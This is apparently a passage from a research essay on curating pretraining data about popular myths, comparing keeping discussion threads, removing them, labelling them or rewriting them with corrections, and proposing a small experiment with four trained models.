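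The comparison with myths is loose because a myth, unlike an insult, can't be recognized from its wording. A model can learn to represent a claim as a myth only if something else in the training text marks it as one, such as a rebuttal or a conflict with other knowledge. The argument is therefore stronger for keeping the whole thread than for keeping only the opening post. This fits the earlier finding that small models can store both a true and a false answer and choose between them based on the source.

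According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers have found that including harmful text in pretraining sometimes makes the resulting system safer and sometimes less safe.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a compromise, in which a language model with 8 billion parameters rewrites unsafe web text to explain its risks and to say why some statements may be misleading. The resulting dataset has more than 100 billion tokens. One of the rules is that every sentence must be safe when someone reads it in isolation. Applied to truth, the same rule would reject this pair of sentences:

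- "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. This is a myth."

It would accept a version that never states the claim on its own:

- "Studies have not found more arthritis in people who crack their knuckles, although many people believe the habit causes it."

Rewriting disputed text before training could greatly change what a model learns. In the experiments on labelled falsehoods, warnings separate from the false text often did little to stop a model from learning it. Putting the correction in the same sentence as the claim, as in "cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis", leaves no false sentence to learn from, though it still mentions knuckle cracking and arthritis together.

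The method in *Safety Pretraining* would probably leave the constructed thread unchanged, because it selects text by a safety score and the knuckle myth isn't dangerous. To use it against myths, developers would need a classifier that detects false claims and a rewriting model that gets the facts right. If that model treated the myth as true, it might add a warning to the rebuttals instead of to the myth. The method was designed to make models behave more safely, so the paper's results are not evidence about factual belief.

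Labels leave the text unchanged, which avoids the risk of a bad rewrite, but someone or something still has to judge which comments are false and which are reliable. As described earlier, site names and votes aren't a dependable way to tell.

Researchers could compare these options directly at moderate cost. Ettinger and colleagues released their web text along with a sample mix of about 150 billion tokens for small experiments. A team could find the threads about a few dozen myths in the sample and train four small models on it: one with the threads unchanged, one with them removed, one with flashcards in their place, and one with corrections written into them. Asking each model the same questions about the myths would measure belief, which none of the curation studies described here did.
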